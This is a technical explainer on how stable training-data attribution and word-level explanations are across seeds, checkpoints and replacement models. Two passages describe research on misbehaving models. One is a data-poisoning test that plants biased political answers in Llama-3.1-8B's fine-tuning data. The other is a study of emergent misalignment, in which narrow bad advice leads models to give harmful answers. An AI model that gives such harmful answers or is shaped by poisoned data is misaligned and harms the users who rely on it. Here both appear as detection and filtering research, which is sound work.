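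Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE estimates it from one, with a second model trained alongside to remove shared trends. After each pass through the data, f-INE compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of a random batch, once with the training example in the batch and once without. It uses these two sets of comparisons in place of the two groups of runs. They measure how the example's effect varies during one run, which is only indirect evidence of how it would vary between seeds.

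### The poisoning test on Llama-3.1-8B

To test the method on a language model, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to a small instruction dataset, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it with three seeds. The model then gave more negative answers about both subjects, so the method should rank the biased examples high as causes.

For Biden, the top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the biased examples. The top fifth for LESS, the gradient method that Schoenegger and Roth also tested, contained 44 per cent, and a random fifth would contain about 20 per cent. One biased example, a story about Biden's childhood with a slightly negative ending, scored 2.64 on f-INE but only 0.04 on LESS. Its LESS score was low because LESS averages over checkpoints, and the example's gradient matched the test questions strongly at a few checkpoints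 but weakly at most others.

The f-INE scores also varied less between seeds than the LESS scores. For each training example, Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64 per cent lower for f-INE.

That comparison may overstate f-INE's advantage. The ratio becomes very large when an average score is close to zero, as many LESS scores may be, whereas f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the μ furthest from zero. A lower ratio also doesn't show that the same examples would reach the top five in every run. The better detection of biased examples is stronger evidence for the method, although it comes from three runs and two subjects.

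### Distributional training data attribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and treat the whole spread of results as the thing to explain. Choose a measurement, such as the probability of "No". Training many times on all the data gives one distribution of results, and training many times without example z gives another. The distributional influence of z is the difference between them:

influence of z = Δ(results with z, results without z)

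Δ can be any measure of difference, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider three. Mean influence is the difference between the averages, and variance influence is the increase in variance when z is removed. Wasserstein influence measures how far the results in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

Suppose every model trained with a certain lease gives "No" a probability of 0.80. Without the lease, half of the models give it 0.95 and the other half 0.65. The mean influence is zero, because both averages are 0.80. But removing the lease raises the variance from 0 to 0.0225, and the Wasserstein influence is 0.15. The lease makes the probability consistent across training runs without changing its average, so it wouldn't appear in a list of the most helpful documents.

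Similarly, in a small regression experiment, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also removed random subsets of the data from two larger tasks and retrained. The top tenth of subsets by mean influence and the top tenth by variance influence overlapped by 8 per cent in one task and 11 per cent in the other, about what chance would give. They compared only 20 subsets per task, so each top tenth contained two.

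This framework also changes what an influence function estimates. The influence formula gives a shift in the model's parameters. Under the assumptions of the proofs, applying that shift to a random model trained on all the data approximates a random model trained without the example. A score from one checkpoint is then a single sample, and averaging scores from many independently trained models estimates the mean influence.

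Leave-one-out retraining can require hundreds of runs to measure the effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, and used unrolled differentiation to forecast the effect of removing single examples. The forecasts were almost uncorrelated with the results in individual runs, but the correlation approached 0.9 as the researchers increased the number of seeds they averaged over into the hundreds. They chose the seeds for the full and reduced datasets independently, so the forecasts did not depend on repeating the same random choices.

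A rough calculation shows why so many runs are necessary. Suppose removing a lease lowers the log-probability of "No" by 0.01 on average, while changing the seed alone makes that log-probability vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The company would need about 800 runs with the lease and 800 without for the effect to be twice its standard error. This fits the table above, where averaging over 20 models improved leave-one-out retraining only a little.

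The experiment on the concrete data supports the idea that single examples have real average effects. It supports influence functions less strongly, because its forecasts came from unrolled differentiation. In a separate test on the same data, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Influence functions did worse at predicting changes in variance. Nobody has shown that either method can forecast the whole distribution of a large language model's answers.

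### Seeds and language models

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, looked for the training examples that produced a planted behaviour in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned to answer one nonsense word with another, first from a few examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of the model's own answers. Three models trained with identical settings but different random seeds gave the planted answer on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test prompts.

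Nautiyal then compared two ways to find answers that contained the behaviour. One ranked answers by the direction of their gradients, and the other only by the size of their gradients. The score is the chance that a method ranks an answer with the behaviour above one without it, after correcting for the answers' fluency. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
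| Gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

A researcher with only the first seed would have concluded that direction is useless and size works well, and one with only the second would have concluded the opposite. Even without retraining, when Nautiyal generated new answers from the second model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than chance.

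The rewarded answers had a more consistent effect as a group. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without them, and the behaviour became 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect on any seed. So a group of examples can have a repeatable effect even when the ranking of its members changes from run to run.

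*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces parts of a language model to training examples and reports that the rankings of those examples stay highly consistent across random seeds. The seeds appear to control the attribution procedure, not the training of the model. If so, the result would show that the method ranks examples consistently for one model. It would not show that the rankings stay the same when the model is retrained, which is a much harder test.

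### Explaining by source instead of by document

If the selected documents change between runs but the group they belong to keeps its effect, it may be better to name the group. Each run might select a different five of the forty nearly identical subletting clauses, but all of them would come from the same collection of leases. An explanation such as "mostly the leases from the company's London flats" could remain true even if every document on the list changed.

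In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on a tabular foundation model, which is trained on many artificial tables and predicts missing entries in tables. They had a record of how a program generated each of 5,000 training tasks, such as whether it removed some values or added a misleading clue. They ranked the tasks by influence, averaged the scores for each way of generating tasks, and measured how well the rankings agreed across seeds and checkpoints.

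| Method | Rank correlation, single tasks | Rank correlation, groups |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method, but Bouadi and colleagues call the gain modest. One might expect a larger gain, because averaging over 1,000 tasks would shrink the noise about 32-fold if the noise in each score were independent. Either much of the noise affects whole groups at once, or the group averages are so close together that small changes reorder them.

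The groups were also not ordinary sources, such as websites or archives, and one task could belong to several groups. Nobody has shown that the numbers would hold for documents and language models.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for language models. It measured how far each training text moved a model towards its final parameters, then grouped the texts by subject. Literature was relatively influential early in training, and science and computing became more influential later. This pattern held across random seeds for models with 160 and 410 million parameters, except in one run already known to have gone wrong.

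Changing the data order disturbed the pattern somewhat more than changing the starting values did. In the digit experiment, new starting values had usually disturbed the rankings more, so neither source can safely be ignored. Nishida and colleagues did not explain single outputs, but when they scored the training texts against particular kinds of text, the result depended heavily on which kind they chose.

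Naming a source also makes an explanation harder to check. An employee can read five leases and object that one of them concerns a shop, but can't check a collection of 4,000. A source-level explanation also treats every example in a group alike, though some matter more than others. When Bouadi and colleagues removed tasks that contained a misleading clue, removing the most influential ones reduced performance 2.7 times as much as removing random ones from the same group.

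When the individual documents change from seed to seed, it is probably safer to attribute an answer to their source and show a few documents as illustrations. But stability alone can't justify that attribution, since a poor method could name the largest archive for every answer and still be stable.

### Seed variation as the baseline

Suppose the company computes a new explanation after fine-tuning, and it includes only two of the original five leases. That overlap can be judged only against the overlap from repeated training on the old data. If repeated training also leaves about two leases in common, there is no sign that the newer leases changed the explanation. If it usually leaves four, the update probably did change it.

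The comparison runs have to resemble the update. Fine-tuning starts from the old parameters, so a fine-tuned model may stay closer to its predecessor than two models trained from scratch are to each other. If the company compared the update with runs trained from scratch, it could mistake a real change for ordinary noise. It should instead continue training from the old checkpoint several times on the old kind of leases, using the same number of steps as the update and a different data order each time. Only a change larger than the differences among those runs is evidence that the new leases affected the explanation.

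## Do examples chosen for one model still matter for a later or different one?

A ranking of training examples computed on one model is often partly useful for another. Researchers have shown this for sets of hundreds or thousands of examples, judged by their average effect on many outputs. The employee has only five leases and one answer, so we have much less reason to expect that short list to carry over. An example can even go from helpful to harmful during a single training run, where the seed and data don't change.

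### The Bayesian influence function

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tracked how the influence of training examples changes during training. The standard influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible, and neither holds partway through training. They therefore used the Bayesian influence function, which needs no Hessian and works at any checkpoint.

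One method replaces the single model with many slightly different ones. A sampler starts at a checkpoint and takes noisy training steps, while a penalty pulls it back towards that checkpoint. Each step gives a nearby set of parameters w that still fits the training data fairly well. For each set, the researcher records the loss on a training example, ℓᵢ(w), and the loss on the output, ℓⱼ(w). If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example helps the model produce that output.

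A short calculation shows why. Give each training example a weight βᵢ, normally 1, and let the probability of the parameters w be proportional to a fixed prior times

exp(−Σ βᵢ · ℓᵢ(w))

Parameters with low losses are then more probable, and raising βᵢ makes example i count for more. Write E for an average over this distribution. Differentiating the average loss on the output with respect to βᵢ gives

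dE[ℓⱼ]/dβᵢ = −E[ℓᵢ · ℓⱼ] + E[ℓᵢ] · E[ℓⱼ] = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

The first term comes from the exponential and the second from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Helpful examples have negative scores here, because extra weight on them lowers the output's loss. Suppose the sampler draws three sets of parameters. The loss on an old lease is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under the three sets, and the loss on the output "No" is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The covariance of the two losses is 0.013, so the score is −0.013 and the lease is a helpful example for "No".

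The formula also covers examples not yet in the training data, which have a current weight of 0. The lease company could therefore score its newer leases before training on them.

### Why influence can peak or change sign

Neural networks often learn in stages. According to the theory that Lee and colleagues use, two kinds of solution compete during a change of stage. They call these phases, and each is a region of parameter space. In the lease model, phase U might be a crude rule that leases forbid subletting, and phase V a more detailed solution that depends on the wording about consent. If V has probability π, a standard identity splits the covariance:

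Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = (1 − π) · Cov_U + π · Cov_V + π(1 − π) · (μᵢU − μᵢV) · (μⱼU − μⱼV)

The terms with Cov_U and Cov_V give the average influence within the phases, and the last term gives the influence between the phases. In the last term, μᵢU is the average loss on example i in phase U, and the factor π(1 − π) is close to zero when one phase dominates and largest, at 0.25, when the two are equally probable.

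Suppose an old lease does slight harm within each phase, with a covariance of −0.02. Moving from U to V lowers the loss on the lease by 0.6 and the loss on "No" by 0.5. When π is 0.5, the between-phase term is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so the total is 0.055 and the lease clearly supports "No". When π reaches 0.95, the between-phase term is only 0.014, so the total is −0.006 and the lease counts slightly against "No" again. An explanation made mid-transition would therefore list this lease as support, but one made a little later would not. The sign can also change without a peak if an example helps within one phase and harms within the other.

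This theory describes an idealised learner that samples from a probability distribution, whereas ordinary training follows a single path. Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap is how the two are linked, so the prediction needed testing on real training runs.

### "Dog" and "sparrow"

Their clearest test used a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. Such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early in training, giving the "dog" example more weight helped the network learn "sparrow" and made it worse at "pine". Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the extra weight made it worse at "sparrow" too.

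For example, suppose the network still gives dogs and sparrows the same prediction for two features, "can move" and "has fur". The right answers are (1, 1) for dogs and (1, 0) for sparrows. With squared loss, the gradient is the prediction minus the right answer.

Early on, the shared prediction is (0.2, 0.2). The gradients are (−0.8, −0.8) for the dog and (−0.8, 0.2) for the sparrow, and their dot product is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. Training on the dog improves the sparrow's prediction, mainly because the network still has to learn that animals move. Later, the shared prediction is (0.9, 0.5), the gradients are (−0.1, −0.5) and (−0.1, 0.5), and their dot product is −0.24. Training on the dog now mostly raises the prediction for fur, which makes the sparrow's prediction worse. Once the network has learned to treat mammals and birds separately, training on the dog has little effect on the sparrow's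 prediction.

Lee and colleagues checked the pattern by retraining the network without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training. The differences in loss rose and fell much as the Bayesian scores did. This agreement is partly due to selection, because they showed the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results. But an exact derivation for this network and the ordinary influence function with damping both gave the same pattern, so the sampler did not cause the change of sign.

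They also removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in a 10,000-pass run. Removing it hurt "cat" the most around pass 3,000 and helped it the most around pass 6,000. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier, as one would expect if the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

Something similar could happen with the leases. An old lease that forbids subletting outright may have helped the model learn that tenants usually need permission. If the model then learns from the newer leases to distinguish between kinds of permission, the old lease could start to make the right answer less likely.

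### Changing influence in language models

The language-model evidence is about groups of tokens, not single answers. Lee and colleagues measured how types of token influenced one another in a 14-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. One type was the induction pattern, where a text repeats an earlier pair of tokens, so a model that has seen "A B" can predict "B" after the next "A". The influence of these tokens on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps, kept growing for roughly 30,000 steps and then declined. Opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became negative.

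A further experiment tested whether timing matters by training a model with 3 million parameters several times, with the same starting values and data order. In each run, induction tokens counted four times as much during one window of 500 steps. In the earliest windows, the extra weight delayed the model's ability to continue repeated patterns or stopped it from developing properly. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, the extra weight made little difference at first, and after step 4,000 it sped up learning. These opposite effects roughly matched the Bayesian scores' predictions. Because all the runs shared one set of starting values, the experiment does not show how much the best window varies with the seed.

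These results are a problem for methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's contributions over many checkpoints. If a lease helps "No" by 0.3 early in training and harms it by 0.3 later, its total is zero. That may be a fair account of its overall effect, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't show that the lease had an effect at both stages.

Comparing the scores themselves between checkpoints is also risky, because each score applies to only one checkpoint. To study how rewriting a training answer changed its influence, Luo and colleagues kept the checkpoint fixed and changed only the example. If an old lease scores 0.6 before an update and 0.2 afterwards, the company shouldn't conclude that the lease lost two thirds of its importance. It is safer to compare the lease with other documents at each checkpoint.

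### Tracing a fine-tuned answer to pretraining data

Most companies fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained on a huge collection of text. An answer from the fine-tuned model may depend on documents from both stages. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, extended influence scores to trace a prediction back through fine-tuning to the pretraining data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* that the language experiments in the 2020 paper covered only a frozen text encoder with a simple classifier on top. They adapted the method to models in which fine-tuning changes every parameter.

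One shortcut is to calculate everything, including the gradient of the pretraining text, at the fine-tuned checkpoint. Bao and colleagues accept this if the model still predicts tokens from the same vocabulary, as it does after fine-tuning to follow instructions. The shortcut fails if fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for instance to make a yes-or-no classifier, because the pretraining loss can't be computed without the original layer.

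Their own formula connects the two checkpoints. It treats the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft as if they minimised the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters θ_pt:

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) · ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

The gradient is zero at the minimum, so

∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α · (θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0

Now suppose that removing a pretraining text shifts θ_pt by a small amount δ. Differentiating the equation shows that θ_ft shifts by

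α · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ · δ

where H_ft is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix. The ordinary influence formula supplies δ. Putting the two together, and leaving out constants that are the same for every text, gives the score

∇m(θ_ft)ᵀ · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ · H_pt⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ_pt)

Here z is the pretraining text, H_pt is the curvature of the pretraining loss, and m is the loss on the fine-tuned model's output.

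The one-parameter model shows what the middle factor does. Pretraining ended at 3, and the formula predicted that removing the training value 6 would lower the parameter by 0.3. Fine-tuning that model on numbers with a mean of 5, with α = 1, moves the parameter to 4. Removing the 6 from the pretraining data would then lower the parameter by only 0.15. With α = 0.1, fine-tuning ends at 4.82 and the effect shrinks to 0.03. In general, where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, a fraction α/(h + α) of the pretraining effect remains. Fine-tuning therefore removes most of the pretraining effect in directions that the fine-tuning data strongly determine, and almost none of it where the fine-tuning loss is flat.

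The weak point is the penalty set by α, which Bao and colleagues add afterwards to represent the assumption that fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. The developer never trained with this penalty. Changing α changes the scores and can also change their order, because it alters the balance between directions. The approximation should also get worse for larger updates, when a company most needs to know what has changed.

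Bao and colleagues report that their score traced facts better than a single-stage influence function, and they applied it to dolly-v2-3b, a public instruction-following model. To save computation, they scored only pretraining texts similar in meaning to the question, so the method would miss any influential text that wasn't similar. Fact tracing is also an easier test than repeating pretraining and fine-tuning without the selected texts. The method can produce a new explanation of the fine-tuned model's answer, but it doesn't make the explanation from the pretrained model valid.

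### From small models to large ones

When a company replaces its base model, the new one doesn't inherit any parameters. An old ranking of training examples is then useful only if different models respond to the same data in similar ways. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this on whole datasets in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of several sizes on each of ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by selection algorithms. They then checked whether the datasets that led to a low loss in a small model also did so in a model with 760 million parameters.

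The losses of a model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the large model, correlated highly with the large model's losses. (An appendix describes the small model as having about 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute, so the exact ratio is uncertain.) The correlation was generally higher for models closer in size. For a model with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, it was still high on four of the six test sets, but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions.

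Small models were informative even on tasks where they did no better than guessing, because a dataset can make the right answer more probable long before it becomes the most probable answer.

The agreement was less reliable for single test items. The small and large models' losses correlated highly for the great majority of items on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, but often did not on SQuAD, which asks for an answer from a given passage. The employee's question about a lease is more like those in SQuAD.

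Khaddaj and colleagues tested influence scores directly only on image classifiers. They computed scores with TRAK and predicted a network's loss on a test image by adding up the scores of the images it was trained on. They then retrained the largest network on many random subsets of the training data and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. On ImageNet, the average correlation was 0.21 at best, and it fell only to 0.19 with scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. The smaller networks' scores were therefore almost as accurate, but the predictions were weak in both cases. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the limits of current methods and to randomness in training.

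They also tested a related use for language models, selecting training data. They scored 80 million texts with models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, averaged the scores over thousands of test questions, and trained the largest model on the texts that scored best. Every scoring model gave better results than random selection, though the benefit began to fall when the scoring model used about a quarter of the large model's training compute. For SQuAD, a text chosen at random from each scoring model's top selections was a set of questions and answers. The three texts were a transcript, a quiz and a city's advice page. Three examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that models may agree on the kind of text that helps without agreeing on the specific document.

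### Bad advice across eleven models

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by swapping rankings of individual training examples between language models and then retraining. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education, had 5,900 examples each. They ranked the examples by how closely their gradients matched the direction that made harmful answers more likely. They measured the result by having another model grade ten answers to each of 44 questions.

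The rankings worked well on the model that produced them. OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers about 45 per cent of the time after training on all the career advice. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing a random fifth hardly changed it. Each result came from 12 training runs with different starting values and data orders, so it is unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

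Different models agreed only moderately on the ranking. On the car advice dataset, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On the other two datasets, some correlations were negative. Different seeds of the same model, the baseline for judging a model change, had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain most of the disagreement between models.

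Even so, a ranking from one model was usually still somewhat useful for another. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with rankings from Qwen and Llama models, the difference between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was generally smaller than with OLMo's own ranking. They found the same when they retrained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B. Using a ranking from a model in the same family didn't reliably help. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model's ranking had only half the effect of the 7-billion-parameter model's own ranking, and some rankings worked better in one direction than in the other.

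Influence may transfer between models partly because some qualities of the advice would affect any model. The most influential examples tended to be more confident and more plainly wrong, such as advice to prepare for a technology career by getting a certificate in typewriting. But those qualities correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting examples by them worked less well than selecting by influence. Rankings also changed little when Paulo and colleagues computed them from half of the questions, or from only one type of question. This stability is good for filtering, but it suggests that the ranking describes a general tendency of the model and would do little to explain why it gave a particular answer.

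### One small model's ranking on three others

In a study of when models decline unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues used each of four models to rank the same 64,000 training examples, then compared the top and bottom 1,600 from each ranking. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5 per cent of their top sets and 49.5 per cent of their bottom sets, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected by chance.

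For Gemma3-4B, by contrast, between 12.5 and 15.2 per cent of the bottom set appeared in the top sets of the other models, at least five times the share expected by chance. The estimated influence of these examples probably changed sign between models, so documents that seemed to encourage one model to decline seemed to discourage another from declining. If the same happened with the lease company's replacement model, a document on file as support for "No" could be evidence against that answer.

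They then used the OLMo2-1B ranking to choose examples for the other three models. In line with their earlier results, they rewrote the answers in the chosen examples instead of deleting the examples, so that they taught the model either to decline or to comply. The OLMo2-1B ranking sometimes had a stronger effect than a model's own ranking and sometimes a weaker one, depending on the model, the stage of training and which end of the ranking the examples came from. It generally did better than random selection.

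This result is encouraging for steering large models with less compute, but it is weak evidence about explanations. Rewriting an example's answer discards what the example originally taught. The borrowed ranking may have worked because it picked out prompts about unanswerable questions, which are useful for teaching any model to decline. If so, its success doesn't show that the original examples shaped the larger model's behaviour. Deleting or upweighting examples had unreliable effects even when they were chosen using a model's own ranking.

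### Why averages can transfer when short lists do not

The three transfer studies seem to disagree about how far models share their influential examples, but they measured different things.

| Test | Measured on | Training data compared or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues, language model losses | Average loss on six test sets, with a separate check of single items | Ten whole datasets |
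| Khaddaj and colleagues, image scores | Loss on single images, averaged over the test set | Large random subsets |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, text selection | Average accuracy on two test sets | Millions of selected texts |
| Paulo and colleagues | Share of harmful answers to 44 questions | A fifth of 5,900 examples |
| Luo and colleagues | Share of unanswerable questions declined | 1,600 of 64,000 examples |

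None of these studies took the top five examples for one output and tested them on another model. The image test comes closest because it scored training data for one image at a time, but scores can predict well for a large random subset without putting the right five images at the top.

For a rough estimate, suppose two models give bell-shaped scores to the 5,900 pieces of advice, with a correlation of 0.5, and that the scores accurately predict the examples' effects. The top fifth by a model's own ranking scores 1.4 standard deviations above average. The top fifth by the other model's ranking scores 0.7 above average on the first model, so using the other model's ranking achieves half the effect. But the two top-five lists would share only about a quarter of an example on average, so most pairs of lists would have nothing in common. Even with a correlation of 0.8, typical of two seeds in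 the study of bad advice, the lists would share only one or two examples.

Real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve, and models might agree better on a few outstanding examples. Still, moderate agreement over a whole ranking can make filtering useful while leaving the short lists almost entirely different. As with the forty subletting clauses, the old five examples might still support the answer after dropping off the list, or might never have supported it even if the list stays the same.

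Every model in these experiments was trained on the same data, but the supplier of a replacement model may never have used the company's old leases. In that case, the leases can't be the reason the new model answers "No", even though a training step on them might make that answer more likely. Before testing an old list on a new base model, the company has to find out whether that model's training data included the listed documents.

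If they were, the old ranking is still a useful place to start. The company could take its top few hundred documents, add some newer leases and some random documents, and score them all on the new checkpoint. That would take much less computation than scoring everything, and the random documents would give some indication of whether the old ranking had missed much.

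## Do word-level and self-written explanations still hold after the model changes?

Word scores and written explanations refer to the clause that the employee pastes in, not to the training data. A developer can therefore produce them for any replacement model, even if it was never trained on the company's old leases, and compare them with the previous model's explanations.

Word scores often don't hold when the model changes. Models that differ only in their random seed can give a text the same label and still highlight quite different words. Written explanations lose little faithfulness on average when a developer compresses the model, although one model's explanations lost about half. The most encouraging result is that when models trained to explain themselves changed their behaviour, their new explanations reflected the change.

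### Two ways to score words

LIME finds word scores by deleting words and watching the output. Two other common methods use the model's internal calculations instead.

Integrated gradients starts from a blank input b and moves in small steps to the real input x. At each step it records how fast the output f rises with each part of the input, then averages those rates:

score of part i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the way from b to x

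Suppose f = x₁ · x₂, the blank input is (0, 0) and the real input is (2, 3). The rate for x₁ equals x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. By the same reasoning, x₂ scores 3, and the scores add up to the output, 6. A quicker method, gradient × input, uses only the rates at the end of the path. It gives each part a score of 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the output.

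Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the words. If a unit's share, called its relevance, is 0.4 and the unit received 3 from "consent" and 1 from "flat", then "consent" gets 0.3 and "flat" gets 0.1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

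Both methods always give the same scores for the same model and text, so any difference between two models' scores for a text comes from their parameters.

### The same label for different words

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same pretrained model 200 times to tell opinion pieces from news reports on a Belgian broadcaster's website. The model was CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the new output layers, the order of the 8,000 training articles and which units were randomly switched off during training.

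They selected sets of 100 models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and used LRP to explain two short news texts that the models labelled alike. For each text, they repeatedly paired 50 of the explanations with 50 others and computed the correlation, which would be 1 for identical explanations and about 0 for random ones. For the 100 most accurate models, the correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other.

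In a third example, a news article, two of the models gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while another gave most weight to words such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader shown only one of these maps would conclude that the model had recognised either the style of a news report or its subject, depending on the seed.

Other attribution methods may give steadier results. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measured how strongly such methods favour particular words and positions, and found that some methods were more consistent across seeds than others. A change in scores may also be steadier than the scores themselves. In Ciaperoni and colleagues' medical-advice model, the score for "mild" rose the most with all three seeds, though for only one prompt.

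### Correlation with the mean explanation

Two texts are a narrow basis for a conclusion. To study more, the same research group needed a single number for each text, so Bogaert and Standaert (2024) proposed a signal-to-noise ratio in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*. The signal is how much the average scores differ from word to word, and the noise is how much each word's score varies between seeds.

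This ratio can miss disagreement about which words matter. Suppose two models score three words (4, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 0), and another two score them (2, 3, 2) and (4, 1, 0). The average is (3, 2, 1) for both pairs, and each word's two scores always differ by 2, so the ratio is the same. But only the first two models rank the words in the same order.

In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert therefore recommend correlating each model's scores with the mean scores of models left out of the comparison, and averaging the results. In the example, both models in the first pair have a correlation of 1 with the average. In the second pair, the correlations are 0 and 0.96. But this measure can't detect when the same amount is added to every word's score.

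It also gives higher numbers than a comparison of two models would, because averaging removes noise from one side. If any two models' scores correlate at r and differ only by independent noise, each model's scores correlate with the mean of many others at about √r. A correlation of 0.7 with the mean then corresponds to only about 0.5 between two models. The lower figure applies to the lease company, because it compares one old explanation with one new one.

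### What makes word scores more or less stable

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) used this measure in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* to find out what affects stability. They again fine-tuned 200 models for each task, kept 100 with similar accuracy, and explained only texts on which all the models agreed.

Their simplest task had 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes. Every sentence in one class contained the name "John", and those in the other had "James" in its place. The explanations were almost perfectly stable, with nearly all the relevance on the name. This helps in interpreting the other results, because it shows that LRP gives stable scores when the models have to rely on one word.

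Shuffling the words in each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable. The drop was significant for all but one of the texts compared, even though the answer could still be inferred from the name.

Replacing "James" with a random word had a larger effect. The models could still classify every sentence correctly by checking for "John", but sentences in the second class no longer contained a word that identified their class. For those sentences, the correlation with the mean fell to around 0.7. The same problem could arise with leases. If the model answers "No" because the clause never grants permission to sublet, the reason is a missing phrase, which can't receive a word score.

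The task affected the stability of the explanations most. Loncour and colleagues compared the news articles with scientific abstracts on astrophysics and number theory, and attributed the gap in stability to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary. The texts also differed in length and language, so vocabulary may not be the only cause.

### Does training fewer bits help?

In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert used the news task to test whether explanations vary less when fine-tuning changes less of the model. They counted the bits that fine-tuning affects, which they call the fine-tuning surface. They reduced this number by quantizing the parameters to four bits, by freezing the pretrained model and training only the output layers, or by doing both.

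| Model | Bits fine-tuned | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 3.5 billion | 96.0 |
| Fully fine-tuned, then quantized | 74 million | 96.7 |
| Frozen | 18 million | 96.0 |
| Frozen and quantized | 2.4 million | 95.2 |

Freezing clearly reduced the noise in the explanations, but quantizing did not. The frozen and quantized model had the fewest fine-tuned bits, yet its word scores tended to vary more than those of the full-precision frozen model, so the number of fine-tuned bits doesn't predict stability well.

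Bogaert and Standaert quantized the models after fine-tuning, so each one kept whatever differences its seed had already produced. This makes the quantization result less surprising. Their experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer fine-tuned a model with fewer bits from the start.

Freezing has a large effect, at least in the short text examined in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*. When each explanation kept only its seven highest-scoring words, the explanations from the 100 frozen models included only 10 different words in total, while those from the fully fine-tuned models included most of the words in the text.

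But Bogaert and Standaert point out that freezing hides the problem more than it solves it. The frozen part also came from one random training run, which nobody repeated. If the lease company trains only the output layers, its word scores will probably stay similar from one fine-tuning to the next, but freezing won't keep them similar when the company changes the base model.

### Words that can stand in for each other

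Two models can also disagree because the text contains several equally good clues. Suppose "written" and "consent" almost always appear together in leases. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate models, one relying on "written" and the other on "consent".

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a short proof about rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. A ranking should be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If one of two equally good models relies more on "written" and the other more on "consent", a faithful and complete ranking has to put "written" first for one model and "consent" first for the other, so it cannot be stable.

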